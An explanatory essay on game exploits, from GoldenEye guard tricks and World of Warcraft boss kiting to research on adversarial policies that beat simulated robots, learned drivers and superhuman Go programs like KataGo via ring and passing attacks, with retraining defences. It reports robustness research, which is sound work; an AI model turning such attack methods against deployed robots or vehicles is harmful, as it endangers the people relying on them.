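Like the release timer in Pac-Man's ghost pen, the rule behind this pathing exploit was probably there to stop characters from getting stuck. Without the relaxed rule, the guard would keep spinning and never open the door. Whiteted could not find another door with suitable geometry, because the exploit relies on a ramp edge that is split into two pieces. Knowing this trick would help a tester look for dodge points that ignore part of an obstacle, but it would not give the tester a second working exploit.

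### Walls that only one side can see

GoldenEye's guards check whether they can see the player by using the floor tiles that characters stand on, according to Game Developer's account, which is based on an interview with David Doak, who worked on the game. A guard can see the player only if the player's tile is in the same room or an adjacent one and a simple check finds that the two tiles are visible from each other. This takes much less computation than casting a ray through the level, which the game doesn't do, but it fails in a few places. On the Dam level, the player can cause trouble close to certain guards without being noticed, because the tiles at the top of a ladder are visible only from the tiles at the bottom.

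The Elite Wiki's *Perfect Dark Collision Detection* describes a different mismatch in Perfect Dark, the same studio's next shooter. The game checks the player's shots against the polygons it draws on screen, but it checks guards' sight and shots against a separate set of simplified shapes, mostly tiles and blocks. Each shape can have one flag for blocking sight and another for blocking shots. Almost all floors and walls have both flags, but catwalks and railings can lack them.

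In Perfect Dark, the result of a guard's sight check can differ from what the player sees wherever the simplified shapes don't match the drawn polygons. A gap between two wall tiles can let the check pass through what looks like a solid wall. A block that sticks out further than the object on the screen could also hide a player who has a clear shot at the guard, though the wiki does not list a trick of this kind. The exploits it connects with the simplified shapes involve the player's own movement, such as walking along the top edge of a ramp's side to get past a laser. So the mismatch is a well-documented opening for a perception exploit, but a tester who looked only at the screen could easily miss it.

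### What a save state is worth

Suppose a trick has five steps, each of which works one time in ten regardless of what came before. A player who starts again after every failure has to get all five right in a single attempt. The chance of that is $(1/10)^5$, so it takes 100,000 attempts on average. A player who saves after each success needs about ten tries per step, or fifty in all. For $n$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$, the averages are

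$$\frac{1}{p^n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{n}{p}$$

A sixth step would raise the number of attempts needed to a million without saving and sixty with it. The comparison is slightly unfair because most of the 100,000 attempts needed for five steps end at the first. Counting every try at a single step gives about 111,000 tries without saving, still more than 2,000 times as many as with saving. Even a player who can save only once, after the third step, needs only about 1,000 attempts to get there and 100 more to finish.

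These numbers hold only if a save state restores everything that affects the outcome. Emulators come close, which is why a file of button presses can reproduce a whole run. FitterSpace lists the emulator version and settings and gives a checksum, a short code for confirming that two copies of a game are identical. Small differences still matter. Wyster's run lost synchronisation with one graphics plug-in, so Wyster split it into fourteen segments for viewers, each with its own save state. After an exact reset, pressing the same buttons will produce the same failure, so the player has to change something, perhaps by waiting a frame, to get a different result from the game's random numbers.

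Retries also have to be quick. A player attempting the decoder door on a console has to play up to the guard again after each failure, but with an emulator they can reload just before the shot.

The player must be able to tell when a step has worked. If the only sign of success is the door opening at the end, the player can't tell which earlier states are worth saving, and the average goes back to 100,000. A memory viewer can show whether an earlier step worked. When Wyster's run appeared, another player asked whether Wyster had located a guard's position in memory, because luring guards to the glass door on the Aztec level seemed so unreliable.

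The calculation also assumes that success at one step does not spoil the next. On GoldenEye's Bunker 2 level, luring early the guard who carries the clipboard usually sends another guard, who has the key to a safe, along a bad route. A player who saved right after the first success might have been unable to achieve the second from that save. Wyster gave up on the key guard after what the notes call "countless attempts" and handed the level to Scaredsim. The finished run achieves both by being fast enough, which saved five seconds.

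### What the lists leave out

That admission is unusual, since the records mostly leave out failures. FitterSpace similarly reports finding no way to control where the guards go on the Wii version's Dam level, though it might be possible. A rerecord count includes failed tries within a published run, but it doesn't separate attempts to find a new exploit from attempts to save a frame on an old one.

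*Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) found little scholarly work on speedrunning, much of it about narrative and social questions. Ricksand, writing about the rules of glitchless runs, also calls the subject comparatively neglected.

Forward and colleagues come closest to a systematic count. They took 237 glitches in four Mario games from a fan wiki and sorted them by probable cause, using categories from software security. The largest group, 45%, involved time and state, such as events in the wrong order and stored values the game fails to clear. In Super Mario 64, a turtle called Koopa the Quick challenges Mario to a race. If Mario is in the air when he triggers the race, the clock does not start until he lands, so a player can fly him from cannon to cannon, land at the finish and win in zero seconds.

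The share of time-and-state glitches rose from 28% in Super Mario Bros. (1985) to 54% in Super Mario 64 (1996). The researchers suggest that this came from more code and more interacting state. A reconstruction of the later game's code has over 600,000 lines, compared with about 8,000 for the earlier one. This only loosely fits the idea that state manipulation becomes easier as programs grow, because most of these glitches don't involve tricking a character, and the researchers inferred the causes from how the glitches look in play, without using the games' code. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the three older games, but lacked the skill to do the same for Super Mario 64 and relied on other people's demonstrations.

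Popularity also affects the count. Super Mario 64 supplied 115 of the 237 glitches, and no one can tell how much of that is due to the game and how much to the number of people who have spent decades on it. An obscure game may have a short list because nobody looked for glitches in it. Forward and colleagues speculate that very few people still hunt for bugs in the old spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3.

A trick on a wiki also may not matter to anyone playing normally. One Super Mario 64 technique moves Mario through what players call parallel universes, places where the game's collision checks treat his position as if it were inside the level. It would take twelve hours of building up speed. But requiring precision does little to protect a game from exploits. The player SethBling finished Super Mario World in 45 seconds by lining up objects to the exact pixel until the game jumped to its closing credits.

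### Monsters far from home

In an online game, the company's server controls the monsters, so players cannot save the game before a fight or reload it afterwards. World of Warcraft illustrates what exploits players can still find, and what happens when the developer responds.

In March 2005, Blizzard, the game's developer, added Lord Kazzak, a demon for large groups of players to fight in the remote Blasted Lands. Warcraft Wiki's *Lord Kazzak (tactics)* lists his powers. His volleys of magic hit even players outside his line of sight, and he regained 70,000 health whenever he killed a player or a pet. After three minutes of fighting, he fired a volley every second.

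Kazzak also kept chasing anyone who had his attention. On many servers, players led him all the way to Stormwind, the human capital, by staying just ahead of him, a tactic called kiting. The city was full of weaker characters and every death healed him, so the rampage went on until a Game Master, a member of Blizzard's support staff, intervened. This pathing exploit required neither quick reactions nor knowledge of the code. Each of Kazzak's rules made sense in the Blasted Lands, where the people he killed had come to fight him.

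Blizzard stopped Kazzak from leaving the Blasted Lands. Engadget's *WoW Moviewatch* (2006) described him as "leashed" by November 2006 and gave the attacks on Stormwind as the probable reason. A leash is a rule that makes a monster give up a chase and return home. Warcraft Wiki records no way around Kazzak's boundary.

Players found a way around the usual leash on ordinary monsters, which limits how far or how long they chase a player. Navak (2019), in *Leash Behavior & Kiting Mobs*, tested this leash in World of Warcraft Classic, a re-release of the original game, and found that it depended mainly on time, not on distance as many players thought. Navak walked slowly in some trials and zigzagged in others to separate the effects of the two. Low-level monsters turned back after about 11 seconds and the highest-level ones after about 15, but a monster that stayed within some 10 to 15 yards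 of its starting point would chase forever.

Any hostile act by the player restarts the clock. In the original game, Navak had taken a character named Gamon to the distant region of Silithus by casting a weak curse on him every ten seconds. Navak also found a method that needs no attack by the player. Outrunning a monster for several seconds and then letting it land one blow also restarts the clock. Navak worked out this state manipulation of a timer by experiment, from outside the program.

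Blizzard's *Bugfix for Solenor the Slayer and Other Enemies* confirms part of this. Monsters that were supposed to fight as a group had been giving up the chase separately, and at least one player had used this to pull a boss away from his guards. After the fix, hitting any one of them keeps the whole group in pursuit, so players can no longer split it up. Blizzard notes that a player who keeps hitting them can still lead the group across the zone, which it says is how the original game behaved.

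Players can also exploit the way monsters return home. A monster that gives up a fight enters a state called evading, in which attacks do not affect it. In *Vanilla Boss Exploits*, Eoy recalls that raiders fighting a boss named Gothik could jump along the walls to put all his helpers into this state, then kill him without having to fight them. These are one raider's memories, and Eoy admits to repeating some rumours and doubts others. However, Blizzard itself acknowledged a fault with evading. In *Blue Post*, Kaivax announced a fix in January 2020 for a monster named Somnus, who had been getting stuck in that state when players lured him a long way.

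Eoy also describes a loop that doesn't depend on a leash. Players led a boss called Broodlord to a room with two floors and attacked him from the upper one. When he ran all the way up to reach a player, that player jumped down, and he ran all the way back.

Blizzard's boundary for Kazzak did not apply to Teremus, a dragon from the same region. Teremus has no leash in Classic, which Mein-MMO's *Streamer pulls a dragon across WoW Classic and devastates cities* calls a feature, not a bug. According to Mein-MMO's *WoW Classic*, a player named Frond said he had brought the dragon to Stormwind every day for more than four months. The longest battle lasted 57 minutes. Other players reported him daily, but he was never punished, and he said he would stop if a Game Master told him to.

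## Experiments with simulated robots and trained opponents

Speedrunners look for a guard's weaknesses by hand, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) automated the search in *Adversarial Policies*. They introduced adversarial policies, which are opponents trained to beat one agent, and tested them on simulated robots. Because they controlled the simulator and both players, they could also run controlled experiments, which players of a finished game can rarely do.

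Researchers have since attacked many other agents in this way, including the Go program KataGo. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, has a separate category for adversarial policies, with examples from 2020 to 2026.

### Two players become one

The attacker and its target, the victim, play a game in which both act at every step. Gleave and colleagues keep the victim's policy fixed. They argue that this is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. To the attacker, a fixed victim is just another part of the world, like gravity. What remains is an ordinary learning problem with one player:

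$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the game, $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's action and $a_\nu$ is the victim's. $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state in the two-player game once both players have acted. $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's fixed policy, and $\sim$ means that the program draws the victim's action at random from the probabilities this policy assigns in state $s$. $T_\alpha$ is the game from the attacker's side, where a new state follows each of its actions.

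Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, write the same rule as a sum over the victim's possible actions, which makes it easy to try with invented numbers. Suppose a runner will step left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Given what the attacker is doing, a left step ends in a fall 20% of the time and a right step 70% of the time. The runner then falls with probability

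$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.25$$

The attacker only has to play many games and learn from the results. It doesn't need to know these numbers or the weights of the victim's network.

The attacker can harm the victim in two ways. It can act on the victim's body through $T$, for instance by tripping it. It can also change $s$, which includes the attacker's own posture, so that the victim's policy makes a worse choice on the next step. If a strange posture changed the runner's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of a fall would double to 0.5 without any contact.

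### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018, in four simulated games.

| Game | Contest | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it | 1 |
| Kick and Defend | A kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper | 3 |
| Sumo Humans | Two humanoid wrestlers each try to stay up longer than the other | 3 |
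| Sumo Ants | The same contest between four-legged bodies | 4 |

Each agent received the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, rather than camera images. The victims had trained by self-play for between 680 and 1,360 million steps, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, so blockers got no separate reward for blocking.

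In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker drops to the ground and stays there in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without coming close to being tackled. The attacker wins 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The attackers in Kick and Defend also stay on the ground. These figures slightly overstate the method's typical performance, because Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker five times from different random starting points and reported the best.

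The results in Sumo were weaker. A wrestler that falls loses at once, so the attacker could not lie down and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. A rule change accounts for part of the 88%. In the original game, a wrestler who fell before the opponent had touched it got a tie, but Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss so that attacks without contact could succeed. The attackers did poorly in Sumo Ants.

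### Blindfolding the runner

A video of the runner falling over doesn't show whether the attacker confused it or got in its way. To find out, Gleave and colleagues masked the opponent's position in the runner's inputs, replacing it with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The masked runner then faced the same attacker as before, but its inputs showed an opponent that never moved.

| Runner in You Shall Not Pass | Loses to a normal blocker | Loses to the attacker |
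|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | About 1% |

A runner that can't see its opponent does worse against a normal blocker but much better against the attacker, which it beats 99% of the time.

The attacker's body, the attacker's policy and the physics are the same in both cases. If the attacker won by tripping the runner or blocking its path, a runner that couldn't see the attacker should trip at least as often. The harm must therefore come through what the runner observes. The attacker's posture changes the runner's input, and the runner's policy responds with movements that make it fall. The pattern was similar in the other games, though less clear. The test doesn't identify which feature of the posture causes the falls, because the mask replaces all the opponent's joint positions at once.

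The bucket trick on Skyrim's shopkeepers and the attack on this runner both exploit perception. The shopkeeper fails because the bucket blocks its view, while the runner fails with accurate information about every joint of its opponent and would have been saved by not seeing it. An ideal reasoner could always ignore extra information, but Gleave and colleagues point out that it can hurt these agents, because an opponent can manipulate anything they observe about it.

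The masking result also undermines a common assumption about self-play, that players can be ranked from weak to strong. The attacker beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner does better than the masked one against normal blockers, and the masked runner beats the attacker. An agent that has beaten every earlier version of its opponent may still lose to one it has never met. The attacker's 86% is also a lower limit on how often the sighted runner can be beaten, since the worst possible opponent would do at least as well.

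### Whether strangeness is enough

A simpler explanation is that the runner had never encountered an opponent lying on the ground, and that any unfamiliar behaviour would have made it fail. Gleave and colleagues tested this with two other unfamiliar opponents, one that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints.

Both won less than 1% of games in Sumo and in You Shall Not Pass. The Sumo result is weak evidence because a limp humanoid presumably falls over and loses under the rules. You Shall Not Pass is a much better test because a limp blocker ends up on the ground, just as the attacker does. The runner still gets past the limp blocker almost every time, so the attacker's particular posture matters, and the attacker had to search for it.

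In Kick and Defend, the random and limp goalkeepers won 30 to 50% of games. The kickers may simply miss often, or the goalkeepers' strange behavior may have disrupted them, so unfamiliarity alone could explain part of the trained goalkeepers' success in that game.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations, or internal numbers, of the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activations that a normal opponent produced and used it to measure how unusual the activations were against other opponents. The attackers produced the most unusual activations, but the random opponent produced nearly as unusual ones, even though it hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, even two of the normal opponents produced activations as unusual as those the random one produced. An alarm triggered by unusual activations would therefore catch the attack but also go off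 for many harmless opponents.

Learned drivers are more easily disrupted by unfamiliar conditions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites self-play drivers that reached their goals over 99% of the time with few collisions. But *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) found that safety depends heavily on how the other cars drive. Its self-play drivers almost never caused a crash when the other cars ran the same kind of policy. The rate was about ten times higher among simple rule-based cars, which follow their lane and keep a gap, even though none of the cars was trying to cause a crash. Training for 100 billion steps did not eliminate the difference.

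The contrast with the runner makes some sense, because a runner can go past a limp body without predicting what it will do, but a driver at a junction depends on how other cars react. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) likewise reports that drivers trained for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation, among other faults. The problem isn't inherent in self-play, though. Distelzweig and colleagues credit an earlier system, GigaFlow, with much better generalisation. Its developers varied the drivers' priorities during training so that each driver met many driving styles, but this took 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving.

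### The robot that froze

Gleave and colleagues suspected that the opponents' complicated bodies made the victims easier to attack, so they compared the two kinds of Sumo. A humanoid attacker controls 24 of the numbers that its victim observes, while an ant attacker controls only 15, and the ant attackers won much less often. However, the two games differ in more than the number of inputs, because a four-legged wrestler is also harder to bring down, whatever it observes.

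*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) uses a far simpler world. A robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person walks on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The robot receives about a dozen exact numbers that give the position of everything and how many boxes the robot and the person are each holding. It earns one point for picking up a box and two for delivering it, and loses 0.005 points per step for up to 500 steps.

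Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a person who moved at random, and all five scored close to the maximum of six points with that person around. They then trained simulated people to lower the robots' scores. In a typical failure, the person loiters near a corner of the map, and the robot stops on its way to the second box and stays there until time runs out. Average scores fell by as much as 126%. A drop of more than 100% is possible because a robot loses 2.5 points if it stands still for a whole episode. Some of the simulated people also froze robots they had not trained against, so an attacker may not need access to its target.

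On video this would look like the GoldenEye guard who spins at the foot of the ramp. The guard is stuck because a wall blocks him, which anyone with the level's geometry can work out. The robot's path is clear, and the only change is the position of a person who cannot touch it and has nothing to do with its task. A programmer writing rules for carrying boxes would have had no reason to look up that position. The learned robot received it along with its other inputs and had to learn to ignore it. When Lim and Soh examined the network, the weights on the person's position had not shrunk to zero.

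An agent can fail in this way even when its attacker controls little more than two numbers. Rich observations may still make things worse, but they can't be the only cause. Lim and Soh suspected gaps in the robots' training. A person who picks a new direction at every step tends to stay around one area, so the robots had seldom seen anyone in the corners. The researchers trained new robots with a person who kept to each direction for 5 to 15 steps and covered far more of the map. The attacks stopped working, even though the network still gave weight to the person's position. It isn't clear whether they trained new attackers against these robots, which would have been a harder test.

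Gaps in training experience could also explain why agents with complicated bodies seem more vulnerable. An agent moving around a small map can visit most of it during training, but no training run can cover every arrangement of a humanoid's joints. Most of the missed arrangements are probably harmless, as the limp blocker was, but an attacker needs to find only one harmful arrangement.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to busier settings, using attackers that take no part in the victim's task. These attackers reduced the success rate of learned drivers by 80% on a simulated highway and by 40% at an intersection, and that of learned StarCraft II armies by 87 to 96% on four maps. These results are harder to interpret than those with the frozen robot, because a car that takes no part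 in the victim's task can still be in its lane, and some of the harm may be plain obstruction.

### Pushes, false readings and a real robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, extended the search to a physical four-legged robot. Their attacker has no body and instead chooses disturbances such as pushes, steering commands and errors in the robot's sense of which way is up.

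The experiments began in simulation with a simple walking controller and pushes of up to 100 newtons in each direction. Four standard tests, which apply random pushes, produced no falls in 1,000 trials. The trained attacker made the robot fall every time. A developer who ran only the standard tests would reasonably have concluded that the controller was safe.

The other controller was much tougher and had been used in a DARPA competition in underground environments. Shi and colleagues let the attacker falsify the robot's orientation by up to three degrees and give it steering commands within normal limits. This toppled the real robot on flat ground, though the researchers stopped it just before it hit the floor. Errors of up to two degrees did not topple it. The robot's own orientation estimates were sometimes wrong by almost three degrees during ordinary indoor walking, so the size of the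 errors was realistic, but chance would rarely produce them in such a damaging order.

Shi and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to bring down the simpler controller in simulation, using joysticks. Only three succeeded, and the quickest of them needed 4 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 for a trained attacker under similar restrictions. But each volunteer had only five minutes, or a little over eight hours for the whole group, while GoldenEye's players have had more than twenty years.

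### What retraining fixes

To defend the runner, Gleave and colleagues trained it against its attacker, and the attacker's win rate dropped from nearly nine in ten to about one in ten. A runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to handle normal blockers. A runner trained against both kept more of that ability, but still lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, about ten percentage points more than before the retraining.

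They then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original attacker had, but they did it by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original had won without touching it. Retraining seems to have fixed the confusion, or at least the new attackers found no way to cause it, but it left an ordinary physical weakness. Bui and colleagues report a more hopeful result from the same four games. Their attackers learned to predict the victim by imitating it and won more often than earlier attackers, but victims retrained against them also resisted attackers trained with other methods.

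Shi and colleagues retrained a simple controller and a tougher one against attackers, with better results for the tougher one. For the simple controller, they first let the attacker push the robot from one side only, then retrained the controller. When a new attacker could push from either side, it won by pushing from the side that the retraining had missed. The tougher controller was retrained with the attacker present in 5% of cases. It then withstood new attackers that could falsify its orientation by up to five degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot, and it followed commands about as well as before.

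Retraining helps learned drivers too, but only partly. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a learned driver crashed in 16.8% of scenes replayed from real traffic and in 40.7% when a trained attacker controlled another car. Some attacks made the driver stall at an intersection without crashing, much like the frozen robot. Across six learning methods, drivers trained on replayed traffic crashed in 37.4% of attacked scenes on average, compared with 28.9% for drivers trained against the attacker. We shouldn't expect that rate to reach zero, because a car that cuts in sharply enough will hit even a perfect driver. Gleave and colleagues similarly limited their study to games with a winner and a loser, because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity like driving.

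As a broader defence, they suggested continually adding new opponents to a pool. *X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this kind for humanoid boxing. Each round of training adds a policy that has learned to beat a mixture of the existing ones. At the start of a bout, the program picks one policy at random and uses it until the end. The system won 97.6% of 16,384 simulated bouts against RoboStriker, an earlier boxing system, mostly because RoboStriker fell over.

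This probably has a less interesting cause than the runner's failure in You Shall Not Pass. RoboStriker has to keep its balance and choose its punches at the same time, while X-Box leaves balance to a separate controller. When Liu and colleagues gave a comparison opponent the same balance controller, X-Box won 64% of bouts, but wins from the opponent falling made up only 3% of all bouts. No robot fell in 18 bouts on real hardware. An attacker trained only to beat X-Box would be a tougher test, and it would have to find something that works against whichever policy the program draws.

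## Experiments with Go programs stronger than any human

Failures in the board game Go are harder to dismiss than those of the simulated runners and wrestlers, which were not very good by human standards and may have lost only because they were weak. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human and have played tens of millions of training games against an opponent that was trying to win. Both players see the whole board, so poor sensors can't be the cause of the failures, and an attacker can only place stones or pass.

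KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is an open-source Go program stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### The rules, and what search adds

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

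In the scoring system used here, White gets 6.5 points for going second, and each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point in areas that only their stones border. A single enemy stone can therefore spoil a large area unless the player who surrounds it captures it before the game ends. The rules remove such a stone automatically only if the surrounding group could never be captured, even if its owner passed every turn. Human players usually agree that the stray stone is doomed and remove it.

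KataGo's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Without search, the program chooses its moves from these probabilities alone. Wang and colleagues estimate that it then plays about as well as a top-100 European player.

Search improves on the network's first guess by looking ahead. KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time, and each addition counts as a visit. When it is KataGo's turn in an imagined position $x$, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

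$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

$\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated chance of winning across the positions already searched beyond that move, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability the network gave that move. $S$ is the number of positions searched from a given point onwards, including that point, and $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the same rule in reverse. After the search, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

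Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the search has examined 100 positions, 90 of them after move A and one after move B. The network gave A a probability of 0.8 and B only 0.01, and the average estimates for the two moves are 0.95 and 0.90. Move A scores $0.95 + 0.8 \times 10/91 \approx 1.04$ and B scores $0.90 + 0.01 \times 10/2 = 0.95$, so the search examines A again. If A is a blunder that loses a large group eight moves later, its average falls only once the search reaches positions that the network rates as bad. Until then, the search keeps spending most of its effort on A.

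KataGo still gains a lot from search. By Wang and colleagues' estimate, it is superhuman with somewhat more than 128 visits per move.

### Losing by passing

As with the robots, the researchers kept the victim fixed and trained an attacker to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but could not read its weights. When the attacker's search reached KataGo's turn, it sampled the reply from KataGo's network instead of assuming KataGo would play a good move. The attacker first trained against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and moved to a stronger version whenever it was winning more than half its games.

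The trained attacker won 99.9% of games against the strongest KataGo network when that network played without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker won by claiming one corner and scattering stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo seems to be in complete control. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends with the scattered stones preventing most of KataGo's territory from counting. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last stone, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% and its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points, although it was one move away from losing by 86.

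Under human conventions KataGo would have won these games, so the trick can look like a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had switched off its options for human-style scoring. Wang adds, in an online discussion of the first results, that KataGo can recognise that passing leads to a forced loss, but lacks the foresight to avoid it when it searches very little. This shows that the failure is real, but also that it is shallow. With only eight visits per move, KataGo cut the attacker's win rate to 15%, and with 32 it stopped losing. (A slower attacker that simulated KataGo's search still won 88% of games at eight visits, but only 8% at sixteen.)

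The researchers then wrote a fix that stops KataGo from passing while it has any legal move outside territory that is permanently its own. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the fixed program, which was otherwise about as strong as before.

Even this simple rule created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. The patched program can't pass, so it eventually has to play there and lose its stones. Another attacker, which started training from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such standoffs. The timer that Pac-Man's designers added to the ghost pen similarly made a new exploit possible.

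### The ring

Wang and colleagues repeated their attack on the fixed program, this time continuing until the attacker faced an opponent that used 131,072 visits per move. The new attacker wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group.

| KataGo's search | Version | Attacker wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | With passing fix | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits per move | With passing fix | 95.7% | 1,052 |
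| 1 million visits per move | Original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits per move | Original | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures are rough because they come from only 50 games each. The true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. But that much search takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, and a program that uses it should win every game against an opponent this bad.

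Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, much more than the passing trick required. (A later estimate of KataGo's training computation lowers the share to 10%.) An earlier version trained with 7.6% won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game. The attacker plays badly from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. Around move 20 the attacker places a small group that any good player would consider dead. KataGo gradually surrounds it with a closed loop of stones. At move 74 the attacker starts to surround the loop from outside, which takes more than 100 moves. Until move 189 KataGo could save the loop with simple moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere, and after that the loop cannot be saved.

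For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when nothing can be done, so a developer can't rely on it for a timely warning.

Wu suspects that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once. Information about a group spreads through the network from stone to stone, and in a ring it can return to where it started, where it could be counted again. The network would then treat a group with a few liberties as if it had plenty. The researchers tested part of this idea by changing one or two stones to break the ring while hardly changing the real situation. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently, so the ring shape does seem to matter, but this doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

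### How much search protects

More search helps KataGo against the ring attack. The expert picked ten positions where KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

The attacker adapted to opponents that searched more. Their decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the ring could be captured, compared with 6.4 for opponents that searched less. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it failed in all five.

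Search seems to protect KataGo well against traps that cause damage within a few moves, such as the passing trick. It helps much less when the attacker can delay the damage, because the search has to look further ahead while guided by a network that evaluates the position as safe. The ring attack works against deep search because the attacker can set up the capture many moves in advance.

### An attacker that loses to beginners

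The ring attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it. Over a month, it played more than 2,300 public games on the Go server KGS and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

This matters because someone could also beat KataGo by training a better Go program, which would reveal little about KataGo's weaknesses. Here, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and beginners beat the attacker. It must be winning through some weakness that is particular to KataGo and similar programs. (The attacker was planning its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, which probably cost it some games, though the researchers doubt that it made much difference.)

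People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS at the time, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several other top programs.

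Pelrine first places a group for the program to surround, then surrounds the resulting ring, and finally secures the capture before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The method doesn't require an exact sequence of moves, which may be why it works on programs other than KataGo. The trained attacker had more trouble with those programs, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

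Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Wu knew that programs had trouble with rings, but nobody knew that an opponent could produce them reliably. A program found the exploit, and people worked out afterwards what it was doing. GoldenEye speedrunners also use computer tools to look for tricks they might perform by hand, but they direct the search themselves.

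### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu began using positions with a ring attack already under way to start 0.08% of KataGo's training games. He had spent several hours choosing and adding examples by hand. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. With moderate search, it won every game.

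Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, and it began beating the repaired KataGo again, still by capturing rings. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% at 100,000. However, its win rate against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 56%.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. New attackers beat all three, but did not always win when the program used a lot of search.

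| Defended program | Attack | Attacker's computation as a share of the victim's | Visits per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| | | | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring with a small group inside | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
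| | | | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring with many loose stones around it | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| | | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a transformer network | Ring | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defence was Wu's own, which by then had grown to a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games. One attack on the December 2023 network, the "gift attack", did not use a ring. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently to set up the recapture of one. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, so KataGo can't recapture, and one of the attacker's groups that had seemed dead comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

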